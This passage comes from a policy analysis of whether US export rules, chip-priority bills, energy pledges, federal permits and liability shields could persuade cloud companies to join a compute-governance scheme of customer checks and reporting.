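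Large firms want these privileges, but it is less clear that they would accept new duties in return. Microsoft's response to an export rule in 2025 is the best sign that a hyperscaler would accept them, but the government withdrew that rule before companies had to comply. In other cases, the government offered benefits with few conditions or asked firms mostly to do what they were already doing.

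### The bargain in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It relaxed this requirement for some countries, small orders and approved companies.

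A White House fact sheet explains how the rule treated different countries, and Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, an essay by an Oracle executive who opposed the rule, counts how many were in each tier:

- The top tier had 18 close allies, which could buy chips without restriction.
- The middle tier had roughly 143 countries, including India, Brazil, Israel and Switzerland, which faced limits on quantity.
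- The bottom tier had 23 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, which could not buy the chips.

In each middle-tier country, companies without special approval could buy about 50,000 advanced chips between them. The limit doubled if the country's government signed an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the limit.

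A company could avoid the country limits by becoming a validated end user. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for "universal" status, which covered their data centres worldwide. Companies from most other countries could apply for "national" status, which let them buy the equivalent of 320,000 chips over two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips for approved companies did not count against a country's allocation, and that the owner of the chips had to apply.

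The licence requirement was compulsory but applying for approved status was optional, so the status worked like the exemption for an abuse deterrence programme in the 2024 cloud proposal.

### What approval offered and required

Universal status still came with limits, which depended on a company's AI computing capacity. The table applies them to an imaginary American hyperscaler with 2 million identical chips.

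| Where the chips are | Maximum share of the company's capacity | Number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 1,000,000 |
| All middle-tier countries together | 25% | 500,000 |
| Any one middle-tier country | 7% | 140,000 |

This company could install 140,000 chips in Brazil, nearly three times the 50,000 available to all unapproved buyers there combined. It would not need a licence for each shipment or compete with those buyers for a share of the country's limit. A company with 200,000 chips could install only 14,000 in Brazil, so the status was worth most to the largest firms.

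In return, an approved company had to meet standards for cybersecurity, staff, ownership and suppliers. It also had to comply with FedRAMP High, a demanding set of security rules for cloud services that hold the US government's sensitive but unclassified data. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, an earlier essay on a leaked draft, Glueck (2025) notes that FedRAMP High involves annual outside audits and strict controls on who has access. He also objects to the draft's certification and twice-yearly reporting requirements.

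These duties overlap with two of the roles that Heim and colleagues proposed for compute providers, securer and record keeper. The Diffusion Rule is therefore a rare case of a government offering hyperscalers a valuable privilege in return for something close to compute governance.

### Oracle attacked the conditions

Oracle could have applied for universal status, but Glueck wanted the government to withdraw the whole rule and consult the industry on a new one. He argued that customers in countries with too few American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, and that universal status came with too many conditions.

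One of his complaints was that a company could fill only three and a half middle-tier countries:

25% ÷ 7% ≈ 3.6

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the company puts the maximum share in each country. If the imaginary company above put 0.5% in each instead, it could serve 50 countries with 10,000 chips each. The limits would have prevented very large data centres in many countries at once, but they need not have left most countries with nothing.

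Glueck's objection to how the rule measured capacity is stronger. Chips that a company used for games or office software in the United States counted toward its total, and so raised the number it could send abroad. If the imaginary company added 100,000 such chips at home, it could install another 7,000 in Brazil, although nothing about Brazil or the company's security had changed.

He also pointed out that FedRAMP High requires data centres to be under US jurisdiction, so no ordinary overseas data centre could comply. Commerce can hardly have intended this, because approval for overseas data centres would then have been useless. The department would have had to adapt the standard, and until it did, companies could not know what compliance would cost.

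Oracle was open to some oversight. Glueck suggested that the government find out who controls the largest clusters of chips and who their customers are, then regulate only those. A customer-check scheme for large training runs would do much the same. He wrote of the chips in Oracle's cloud, "We know exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used." That is hard to reconcile with the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's claim in 2024 that providers could not tell when a customer was training an AI model, though Oracle may have better information than the coalition's smaller members.

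He made these suggestions while arguing against a stricter rule, so they are weak evidence that Oracle would join a voluntary scheme. But they suggest that a scheme limited to very large clusters would meet less resistance than one covering every overseas data centre.

### Microsoft accepted the duties but not the limits

Microsoft was more positive about the security conditions. Its president, Brad Smith, said in January 2025 that the company was confident it could comply with them. In February, he asked the Trump administration to remove the limits on the number of chips in middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres.

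Microsoft was asking for a larger reward in return for the same duties. Still, it publicly supported keeping costly standards when it could have asked a new administration to scrap everything. Its support would be more convincing if it had gone on to apply the standards overseas when doing so would not exempt it from any limit.

Oracle's size might explain why it was more hostile. It has far fewer chips than Microsoft, so a limit of 7% of its capacity would have allowed it much less, and it had announced plans in 2024 to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a middle-tier country. A company that wants to build a few very large data centres abroad has more to lose from a percentage limit than one with a lot of capacity at home. Lack of experience does not explain the hostility, because Oracle had already been through the FedRAMP High process for its government business.

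Nvidia called the rule sweeping overreach. It had little reason to support the bargain, because the rule would have limited its chip sales while giving the privilege of approval to the chips' owners.

### The withdrawal of the rule

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that Commerce told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

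No single replacement restored the tiers or the universal status. The older chip controls stayed in force, and the government negotiated some large sales separately. In November 2025, for example, Commerce announced that G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. The November 2026 rule on remote access added checks on who uses exported chips.

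These events make it hard to judge how well the original offer would have worked. Companies' statements about the rule are public, but the rule was withdrawn before its main deadline, so they didn't have to choose between paying for the security measures and accepting the country limits. The withdrawal may also make firms more cautious about future offers, because a company that had started rebuilding its overseas data centres to the new standard would have lost the promised advantage after four months.

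### Priority for American buyers

The GAIN AI Act, a bill led by Senator Jim Banks, would have put American companies ahead of buyers in China and other countries under US arms restrictions. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) for 2 September would have required a licence to export advanced chips, except to countries on three existing government lists. Applicants would have had to certify that American customers had priority.

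Before exporting a batch of chips to one of the restricted countries, Nvidia or AMD would have had to confirm four things, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*:

- American customers did not want the chips.
- There was no backlog of American orders.
- The export would not delay deliveries to American customers.
- The export would not harm American companies operating in other countries.

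Chipmakers also could not offer a better price abroad, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) explains.

According to The American Bazaar, the bill would also have let "trusted United States persons" move chips between countries without a government export licence, under strict security conditions. A hyperscaler with that status could have equipped its foreign data centres more easily.

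Chipmakers would have had to put American buyers first. Cloud companies would have had priority for chips whether or not they chose to meet the conditions for trusted status.

### Who supported the GAIN AI Act

In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the bill. Google and Meta had not commented, according to The Decoder's account of that report, *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) adds that the bill's corporate supporters favoured the exemption for trusted companies.

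Their support is easy to explain even if they had no interest in oversight. Nvidia would have had to do most of the new work and give up sales, while its American customers would have been served before competing buyers. Google had less to gain because it designs most of its own AI chips. Meta's silence is harder to explain because it relies more on Nvidia, but it has no cloud division, so it has less need to supply customers around the world.

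The exemption is better evidence about whether companies would accept duties, because they would have had to meet security conditions to use it. Amazon and Microsoft apparently thought those conditions were worth accepting to avoid licences. But it is unclear from reports of their support which conditions mattered to them, and they may have hoped the government would interpret the conditions generously.

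Priority could not have secured cooperation from cloud companies, because the bill gave it to American buyers whether or not they checked their customers or reported training runs. A compute scheme would need to reserve the benefit for its members.

### Objections to the bill

Nvidia argued that the bill would interfere with the market unnecessarily. Some officials also doubted that the government needed it, because the Commerce Department could already restrict exports.

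The White House objected for a different reason. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. The administration wanted American technology to dominate foreign markets and had recently made deals to allow some chip sales to China. The act would have made both harder by holding chips back until American demand had been met.

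Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* also opposed the bill, and recommended that the government increase the supply of clean energy, attract AI engineers and promote innovation. Energy supply affects the value of chip priority, because a company that lacks the electricity to run the chips it already has gains nothing from receiving the next delivery sooner.

The bill could also have encouraged American companies to order more than they needed. An unfilled American order could hold up an export, so a firm might place a large order partly to keep chips from a foreign competitor. Regulators would have needed a way to tell real demand from orders that a buyer planned to cancel.

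The Senate passed its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025 with the GAIN text included. That version then had to be reconciled with the House's, as MacKenzie notes in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, and in December negotiators left the GAIN text out. The firms that supported it therefore never received the priority, and nobody found out how many would have sought trusted status.

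### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The government's next offer to the industry was about power. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising that their data centres would not raise household electricity bills. The pledge is voluntary and has no legal penalties.

A February draft had set out duties for both sides. Cai, Plautz and Bikales (2026) described its terms in *White House eyes data center agreements amid energy price spikes*, although a White House official told them the draft was already out of date. The table compares that draft with the final pledge as the president proclaimed it in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

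| Subject | February draft | March proclamation |
|---|---|---|
| New power generation | Companies pay the full cost | Companies build, bring or buy what they need |
| Grid upgrades | Companies pay for upgrades needed to connect data centres | Companies pay for all new upgrades that serve their data centres |
| Unused electricity | Long-term contracts protect other customers | Companies pay their agreed rates even if they don't use the power |
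| Power shortages | Companies voluntarily let operators reduce their supply | Companies coordinate with grid operators |
| Leased data centres | Included | Not mentioned |
| Water | Companies secure enough for new sites without harming local supplies | Not mentioned |
| Government's side | Support for faster grid connections | No specific commitment |

The proclamation thus dropped the clearest reward. Trump did promise at the signing that the government would issue power plant permits within two to four weeks (Long and Behr, 2026, *What to know about Trump's AI deal*). But states are mainly responsible for approving power plants, so the federal government could not deliver all of this alone. Grid operators, utilities and state regulators would also have to cooperate to speed up connections.

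The companies had other reasons to sign. A senior White House official told Long and Behr that the companies needed many government approvals for their data centres, and that the administration expected them to keep the pledge in order to get those approvals. The official also said the pledge formalised practices the developers had already been moving towards. Microsoft had announced similar commitments in January, and some states already imposed comparable duties. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Federal and State Policymakers Target AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that in 2025 Texas made customers that use at least 75 megawatts pay for their connection to the grid, and Oregon required those using at least 20 megawatts to buy power from utilities for ten years or more.

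A company that was already paying most of these costs would have added little to *C*, the cost of compliance, by signing. The public relations value could then be enough reason to sign. Trump described the pledge as "PR help" (Boak, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*).

### Are the companies paying for the grid?

There is no official system for checking whether companies comply with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and the evidence is incomplete. The main dispute is over which costs a company should pay.

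Suppose a new data centre needs a $20 million power line to its site, and its demand also leads the utility to spend $200 million on the regional grid. The data centre should clearly pay for the line, since only it uses the line, but the regional upgrade may also benefit households and other businesses. A promise to pay for all upgrades that serve a data centre could mean paying $20 million, $220 million or something in between.

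In October 2026, three Democratic senators published the results of a nearly year-long investigation. They found that companies were willing to pay for equipment dedicated to their sites but opposed rules that would make them cover the full cost of wider upgrades (EconoTimes, *U.S. Data Center Pledges Leave Grid-Cost Dispute Unresolved*, 2026). The senators also accused the firms of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centres (Popli, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

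The senators are critics of the industry, and their investigation began before the pledge, so some of the opposition they found may predate it. A company can also oppose a law without breaking its pledge. Still, their finding suggests that companies read the pledge narrowly. In January, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) had already said that Google's new commitments covered only part of its data centres' costs. Google disagreed. In a letter published by Warren's office, it wrote that the company, not local residents, paid for any new grid infrastructure its growth required.

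The wider costs are substantial for households but small for the companies. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated from 2025 spending plans that customers in seven eastern states would pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions serving data centres. Five of the largest technology firms plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026, and $3.1 billion is about 0.4% of that. The national total would be higher, but the companies probably resist more because the duty would be open-ended than because they couldn't afford it.

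In July, nearly 200 more organisations joined the pledge, including utilities, data-centre developers and state governors. This made the pledge more practical, because utilities and states have much of the control over electricity rates and grid connections. But Boak found it unclear whether consumers would save money. In Louisiana, critics complained that Meta's pledge gave electricity customers no enforceable protection (Lowe, 2026, *Critics call Meta’s ratepayer protection pledge a ‘meaningless piece of paper’*).

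Congress also kept working on binding rules. In September, Senate Democrats blocked a House bill because they thought it too weak (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). On 9 November, the Senate voted 73–25 to begin debate on a much broader infrastructure bill. One provision would make AI companies and data-centre developers pay for the power and grid improvements they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*).

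The pledge shows how a vague promise can attract many signatures while leaving the most expensive question open. A compute scheme that asked companies to "monitor large training runs" without defining "large" or "monitor" would have the same weakness. The pledge does not show whether firms would accept duties over customers' use of compute in return for faster connections.

### Federal land and permits

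The US government has more control over its own land than over the electricity grid. On 14 January 2025, President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to find sites they could lease to private companies for large AI data centres. Developers would have to pay for construction, supply enough clean power, follow security standards and assess the national security implications of AI models developed there.

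The scheme was voluntary because no company had to build on federal land. It came closer to rewarding AI oversight than the GAIN AI Act or the Ratepayer Protection Pledge because its conditions covered the models as well as the buildings. But a hyperscaler with enough private land could ignore the offer, and conditions on one federal site would not apply to models the company trained elsewhere.

President Trump replaced the order in July 2025, revoking Biden's leasing framework but still making federal land available. The new policy also directed the Commerce Department to offer financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Eligible projects included data centres that added more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.

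A developer could qualify for support because its data centre was large, without making security commitments such as checking customers or letting anyone evaluate its models. If a company can already get support without such commitments, a voluntary compute scheme has to offer something better. The exemption for American companies in the November 2026 export rule has a similar effect.

Permits and local approval could still be valuable rewards. Data Center Watch counted 45 American projects that local opponents blocked or delayed between April and June 2026. They were worth nearly $68 billion, or about $1.5 billion each on average. Assuming the money tied up in an average project could otherwise earn 10% a year, a year's delay would cost its owner about $150 million, more than the hypothetical costs of customer checks and lost sales in the earlier example.

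Companies have responded by spending money on local communities. Amazon has promised more than $1 billion over five years, Google expects to invest $1 billion by the end of 2027, and Meta has set up a $1 billion fund. Most of the opposition is local, and a federal promise of faster permits would not persuade residents who object to higher bills or heavy water use.

### What happens when the shortage ends?

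Earlier access to chips is valuable only if there is a queue. Its value to a cloud company in one year can be written as:

*B* = *N* × *h* × *g*

*N* is the number of chips the company receives, *h* is how many hours earlier each one arrives, and *g* is the profit from each hour of use. This assumes that hours lost at the start cannot be made up later, which is reasonable for chips that soon become outdated.

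In the earlier example, the cloud company stayed out of a scheme because the benefits fell $70 million a year short of the costs. Suppose it buys 100,000 chips a year and makes $1 of profit per chip per hour, half the $2 rental price assumed earlier. The table shows how the length of the queue changes its decision.

| How much earlier the chips arrive | Value of *B* | Result of joining |
|---|---|---|
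| 60 days | $144 million | $74 million gain |
| 30 days | $72 million | $2 million gain |
| 7 days | $17 million | $53 million loss |

A month's advantage is just enough to persuade the company, and a week's is far too little.

The end of a shortage would also increase *S*, the profit on lost sales, because a provider with spare capacity would struggle to replace a customer it refused. If *S* rose from $90 million to $150 million while the advantage shrank to a week, the company would lose $113 million by joining. A scheme that relied on chip priority could therefore lose members just as compute became easier to obtain for everyone, including the customers the scheme was meant to check.

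Export permission is different because the government creates the scarcity. The Diffusion Rule's approved status would have been valuable even if Nvidia had chips to spare, since unapproved buyers would still have faced the country limits. Its value depended on the government keeping those limits, which it dropped within four months.

Electricity will probably remain scarce for longer than chips in places where new power plants and transmission lines take years to build. Long and Behr cite an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that data centres could use 9% to 17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% now. A fast grid connection could therefore be a strong reason for firms to join a scheme.

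A grid connection gives a company less reason to stay in the scheme than to join it, because the company needs each connection only once. Cutting off a running data centre because its owner left the scheme would disrupt hospitals, banks and other customers that had done nothing wrong, so the threat would not be very credible. Chip deliveries and export approvals recur as a company expands and replaces old equipment. A government could make each new approval depend on the previous year's customer checks and reports. A company that stopped doing them would lose future chips but could keep using those it already had.

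## Would protection from lawsuits persuade them?

Protection from lawsuits would probably not be enough to persuade a large cloud company to join a compute scheme. Compute providers rarely face lawsuits over what their customers do, so protection from those lawsuits would save them little. They have more reason to want protection from lawsuits over reporting on their customers, because joining would expose them to that risk.

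A "safe harbour" is a legal rule that shields a firm from some liability if the firm meets stated conditions. Its value to the firm is *L* in the participation condition. The figure of $20 million a year for *L* in the earlier worked example was a guess.

### What could someone sue a compute provider for?

If a criminal used a model trained on rented chips to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would be more likely to sue the model's developer than the compute provider, because the developer chose how to train the model and which safeguards to add. Tort law lets victims claim compensation for wrongful harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that it almost certainly applies to developers already for at least some harms, though courts and legislatures still have to settle the details.

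A compute provider is further from the harm than an AI developer is. Ball argues for protecting developers by pointing out that fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and that nobody would sue a power company because a customer misused electricity. These comparisons fit a company that only rents out machines even better. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), ruling that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their ordinary services.

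That case concerned a federal terrorism law, and a state court might reach a different result if a provider knew about a particular danger and did nothing. No court appears to have decided whether a compute provider is liable for harm from a customer's model. Victims would have some reason to sue the provider, because lawyers tend to pursue whoever has the most money, and a hyperscaler is usually richer than its customer.

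A provider has clearer duties to its own customers. It usually promises them confidentiality by contract, privacy laws protect personal data, and the Stored Communications Act limits what it can tell the government. If a provider leaked details of a developer's next model, the developer could claim heavy losses. A provider can mostly avoid these legal risks by disclosing nothing, which it could not do as a member of a reporting scheme.

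A firm's own reports can also become evidence against it, as in the earlier example of a suspicious job that staff flagged and then allowed to continue. Similarly, if a cloud company advertises that it checks its customers but doesn't, a regulator could accuse it of deception, as the FTC has done with companies that broke their privacy promises. So a voluntary commitment may be easier to enforce than it looks, which gives cautious lawyers another reason to advise against signing.

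### Ball's proposal for private oversight

Ball would offer AI developers legal protection if they accepted oversight by private bodies. The system would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses private oversight bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer decides whether to join, and chooses one of the bodies.
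3. The body sets safety and security standards that demand more than ordinary care, and audits the developer every year.
4. A developer that meets the standards receives a certificate, which protects it from all tort claims over other people's misuse of its models.
5. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body can also withdraw it if the developer stops meeting the standards.
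6. The commission regularly audits each body and decides whether to renew its licence.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a body that behaves negligently, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations.

The certificate would not protect a developer whose model escaped from a test and attacked someone, because no user would have misused the model. It also would not affect claims under statutes such as consumer protection or civil rights laws.

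Ball prefers this system to ordinary lawsuits partly because judges and juries with no expertise in AI would otherwise set the first standards, one case at a time. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball says only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches them.

Developers would choose among competing bodies, an idea Ball takes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets". Competition could keep audits cheap and encourage better methods, but it could also reward whichever body required the least of its members.

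Ball's main safeguard is a collective penalty. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient body, and B's poorly supervised model causes major harm. The commission can revoke the body's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. Even a well-behaved company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax body. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from the boards and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

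The collective penalty might be too severe to use. If one body certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose many blameless companies to lawsuits, and the commission would be under pressure to accept a promise of improvement instead. A power to fine the body or temporarily bar it from taking new members would be more credible for ordinary failures.

### If compute providers were the members

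Ball wrote the proposal for developers, so a version for cloud companies would be an adaptation. Ball also doubts that compute governance suits a domestic system, partly out of concern that monitoring built into chips would create a security weakness and push some AI use underground. Ball does think the government could offer data centres faster permits in return for strict cybersecurity.

In some ways, a cloud company would be easier to certify than a developer. An auditor could sample the provider's large customers, check that it knows who owns them, and compare its usage records with its bills. Certifying a developer requires judging whether a model is safe, which is much harder.

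But the reward would be smaller, because the certificate would protect providers from claims they rarely face. They would probably gain more from protection when they report or suspend a customer in good faith. A developer that lost two weeks of training because of a false alarm might sue for breach of contract. Providers can reduce this risk without a new law by writing contracts that let them suspend jobs, though a large customer might refuse such terms.

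A private body could also collect reports from several providers and notice when a customer split a training run among them. Ball notes that developers who share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, and that an intermediary could help. Cloud companies would run the same risk if they shared information about customers. They might also prefer to give sensitive details to a specialist body than to the government.

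A commission would hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified Amazon, Microsoft and Google, because the three dominate the cloud market. If a provider and its customer both held certificates, a victim could sue only the person who misused the model, who might be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. The law would have to stop Google from using its cloud business's certificate as a defence in lawsuits over the models it develops itself.

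### Laws that protect firms when they report

Since 1992, the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act has protected American banks from liability to their customers for reporting possible crimes to the authorities. Courts have disagreed over whether this protection applies only when the bank suspected the customer in good faith.

Financial institutions file millions of these reports a year, which shows that companies can report customers on a large scale without constant lawsuits. It doesn't show that the shield attracts volunteers, because most of the reports are compulsory. The system is also known to encourage banks to report too much, since a bank risks a penalty if it misses a criminal but little if it reports an innocent customer. A compute scheme could have the same problem, and the many weak reports would make the few important ones harder to find.

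The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a better comparison, because sharing under it is voluntary. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that the act stops regulators from using the shared information in enforcement actions and exempts it from freedom of information requests. These protections would address many of a cloud company's fears about reporting. But a large training run is not in itself a cyber threat, so a compute scheme would probably need a new law.

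Companies have had trouble relying on the 2015 act, which expired on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). Another stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a longer renewal because he wants to add a provision on free speech. A coalition of 35 industry groups is pressing Congress to extend the protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

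The effect on sharing seems to have been modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Existing members had already built their systems, and information they shared while the act was in force stays protected after a lapse. A company still deciding whether to build such a system has more reason to worry about whether the law will protect it next year.

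Legal protection did not keep companies in the government's own sharing programme either. The Record reports that an inspector general found the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, when the act was fully in force. The inspector general partly blamed the lack of a strategy to recruit and keep members. The number of threat indicators fell by 93%, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing. It later recovered, mostly because of one company. A compute scheme would also depend on a few large members.

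### Laws and bills that protect firms from victims

The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism products and services. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which assesses the technology and sets the amount of insurance the company must carry. If victims of a terrorist attack sue over the technology, the Act caps the company's liability at that amount.

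The Department of Homeland Security has approved hundreds of technologies under the SAFETY Act, so companies will submit to a government review in return for legal protection. But the approval also helps them sell security products, whereas a certificate for customer checks might put off a cloud company's customers. Courts have barely tested the protection. After the 2017 mass shooting at its Las Vegas property, MGM Resorts invoked the act because its security contractor had approval, but it agreed to pay victims up to $800 million before a court decided whether the act applied.

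California came close to adopting something like Ball's proposal. As introduced in 2025, its SB 813 offered a near-complete shield against claims for injury and property damage, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. To qualify, an AI model or application needed a certificate from a private body that the state attorney general had approved. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Ball was a fellow at Fathom, although he states in the proposal that it represents only his own views.

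TechNet, whose members include the largest cloud companies, opposed the bill even though it offered protection from lawsuits. It wanted California to use established standards bodies such as ISO and feared that the new bodies would leave out industry expertise. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear. Cloud trade groups made similar objections to the abuse deterrence programme in 2024. In both cases, the groups cared more about unpredictable conditions than about the benefit on offer.

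Lawyers for consumers opposed the shield, and the bill's author agreed to weaken it. Under the weaker version, a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. By January 2026, the bill centred on a state standards commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed voluntary standards and rules for auditors among the bill's provisions, but no liability shield.

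Governor Newsom signed the bill in September, along with another that creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while BSA opposed them because it feared a separate Californian system of standards. OpenAI's support suggests that at least one developer would accept outside auditing without protection from lawsuits.

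At the federal level, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about each model and the instructions that shape its behaviour. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, required less of developers than SB 813 had. It would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms", such as mass deaths, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) adds that a developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Companies that had signed the safety chapter of the EU code might therefore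 have gained this protection without doing anything new.

OpenAI backed the state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits (Tolomia, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was weak and unlikely to pass, and it was still in committee in April. In July, Illinois instead enacted a law that requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). OpenAI supported this law too, as did Anthropic.

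| Law or bill | Condition | Protection | Evidence of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reporting law, 1992 | Report a possible crime | No liability to the customer for reporting | Millions of reports a year, mostly compulsory |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Share cyber threat information as the act requires | No liability for sharing; limits on regulators' use of the information | Participants in the government's programme fell from 304 to 135 in two years |
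| SAFETY Act, 2002 | Government approval and insurance | Capped liability after a terrorist attack | Hundreds of approvals |
| California SB 813, original version | Certificate from an approved private body | Near-complete shield against injury and damage claims | None; the July 2026 version had no shield |
| RISE Act, 2025 bill | Publish technical information about the model | Shield when professionals use the product | None |
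| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 bill | Publish safety documents and avoid reckless conduct | No liability for critical harms | None |

None of these laws or bills covers the duties in a compute scheme, and only the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act and the SAFETY Act provide much evidence about whether companies will volunteer.

### Would a shield make firms less careful?

People who don't pay for the harm they cause have less reason to prevent it, a problem economists call moral hazard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection to SB 813, giving the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue either the company or the developer, because neither had intended the death. The company would also have a reason not to investigate the faults, because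 knowing about them might later look like evidence of intent.

A liability shield can remove a firm's financial reason to take a precaution. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million a year and lowers the chance of a $400 million accident by 2 percentage points. If the firm is liable, the precaution saves it an expected $8 million, which is more than it costs. With a complete shield, the precaution saves the firm nothing, so the firm will take it only if the certificate requires it.

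Ball's exception for gross negligence would help in the self-driving example, because the company knew about the faults. It would help less in the calculation, because a court might well find that a firm that skipped a $5 million precaution was careless but not grossly negligent. The oversight body would then have to require the precaution, and it cannot foresee everything a careful firm would do.

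Limits on the shield can restore some of the incentive, but the effect depends on which harms they cover. Ball suggests that the shield could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. The SAFETY Act does the reverse, leaving the firm liable only up to the amount of its insurance. The table compares the two for a firm at fault, assuming that Ball's shield disappears completely above the threshold and that the firm has $300 million of insurance.

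| Harm | No shield | Shield only below $500m | Liability capped at $300m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | $50m | 0 | $50m |
| $400m | $400m | 0 | $300m |
| $2bn | $2bn | $2bn | $300m |

Ball's threshold gives the firm a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the victims of smaller accidents nothing. The firm also has a lot to gain from arguing that a $510 million loss was really $490 million, and Ball accepts that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage. A cap allows victims of small accidents to receive full compensation, but victims of a $2 billion disaster receive 15% of their losses. For compute governance, which mostly aims to prevent very large harms, Ball's threshold gives firms the better incentive.

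Compulsory insurance could help to pay victims, and insurers could charge careless firms more. But insurers would need accident records to set those prices well, and few exist for advanced AI. A compensation fund could instead pay victims without a lawsuit. The US has one for vaccine injuries, and Ball cites an estimate that it delivers about 85% of the money to victims. A fund would ensure that victims were paid, but it would make firms more careful only if their contributions depended on their safety records.

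Moral hazard is less serious for a company that only rents out chips. Victims can rarely recover anything from such a company now, so shielding it from lawsuits would take little away from them, but would also do little for the company. A narrower shield that covers only a firm's reports about its customers avoids much of this trade-off as long as the firm remains liable for its other conduct, because investigators are better off with a report than without one.

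### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits could become more common. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that many people share. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

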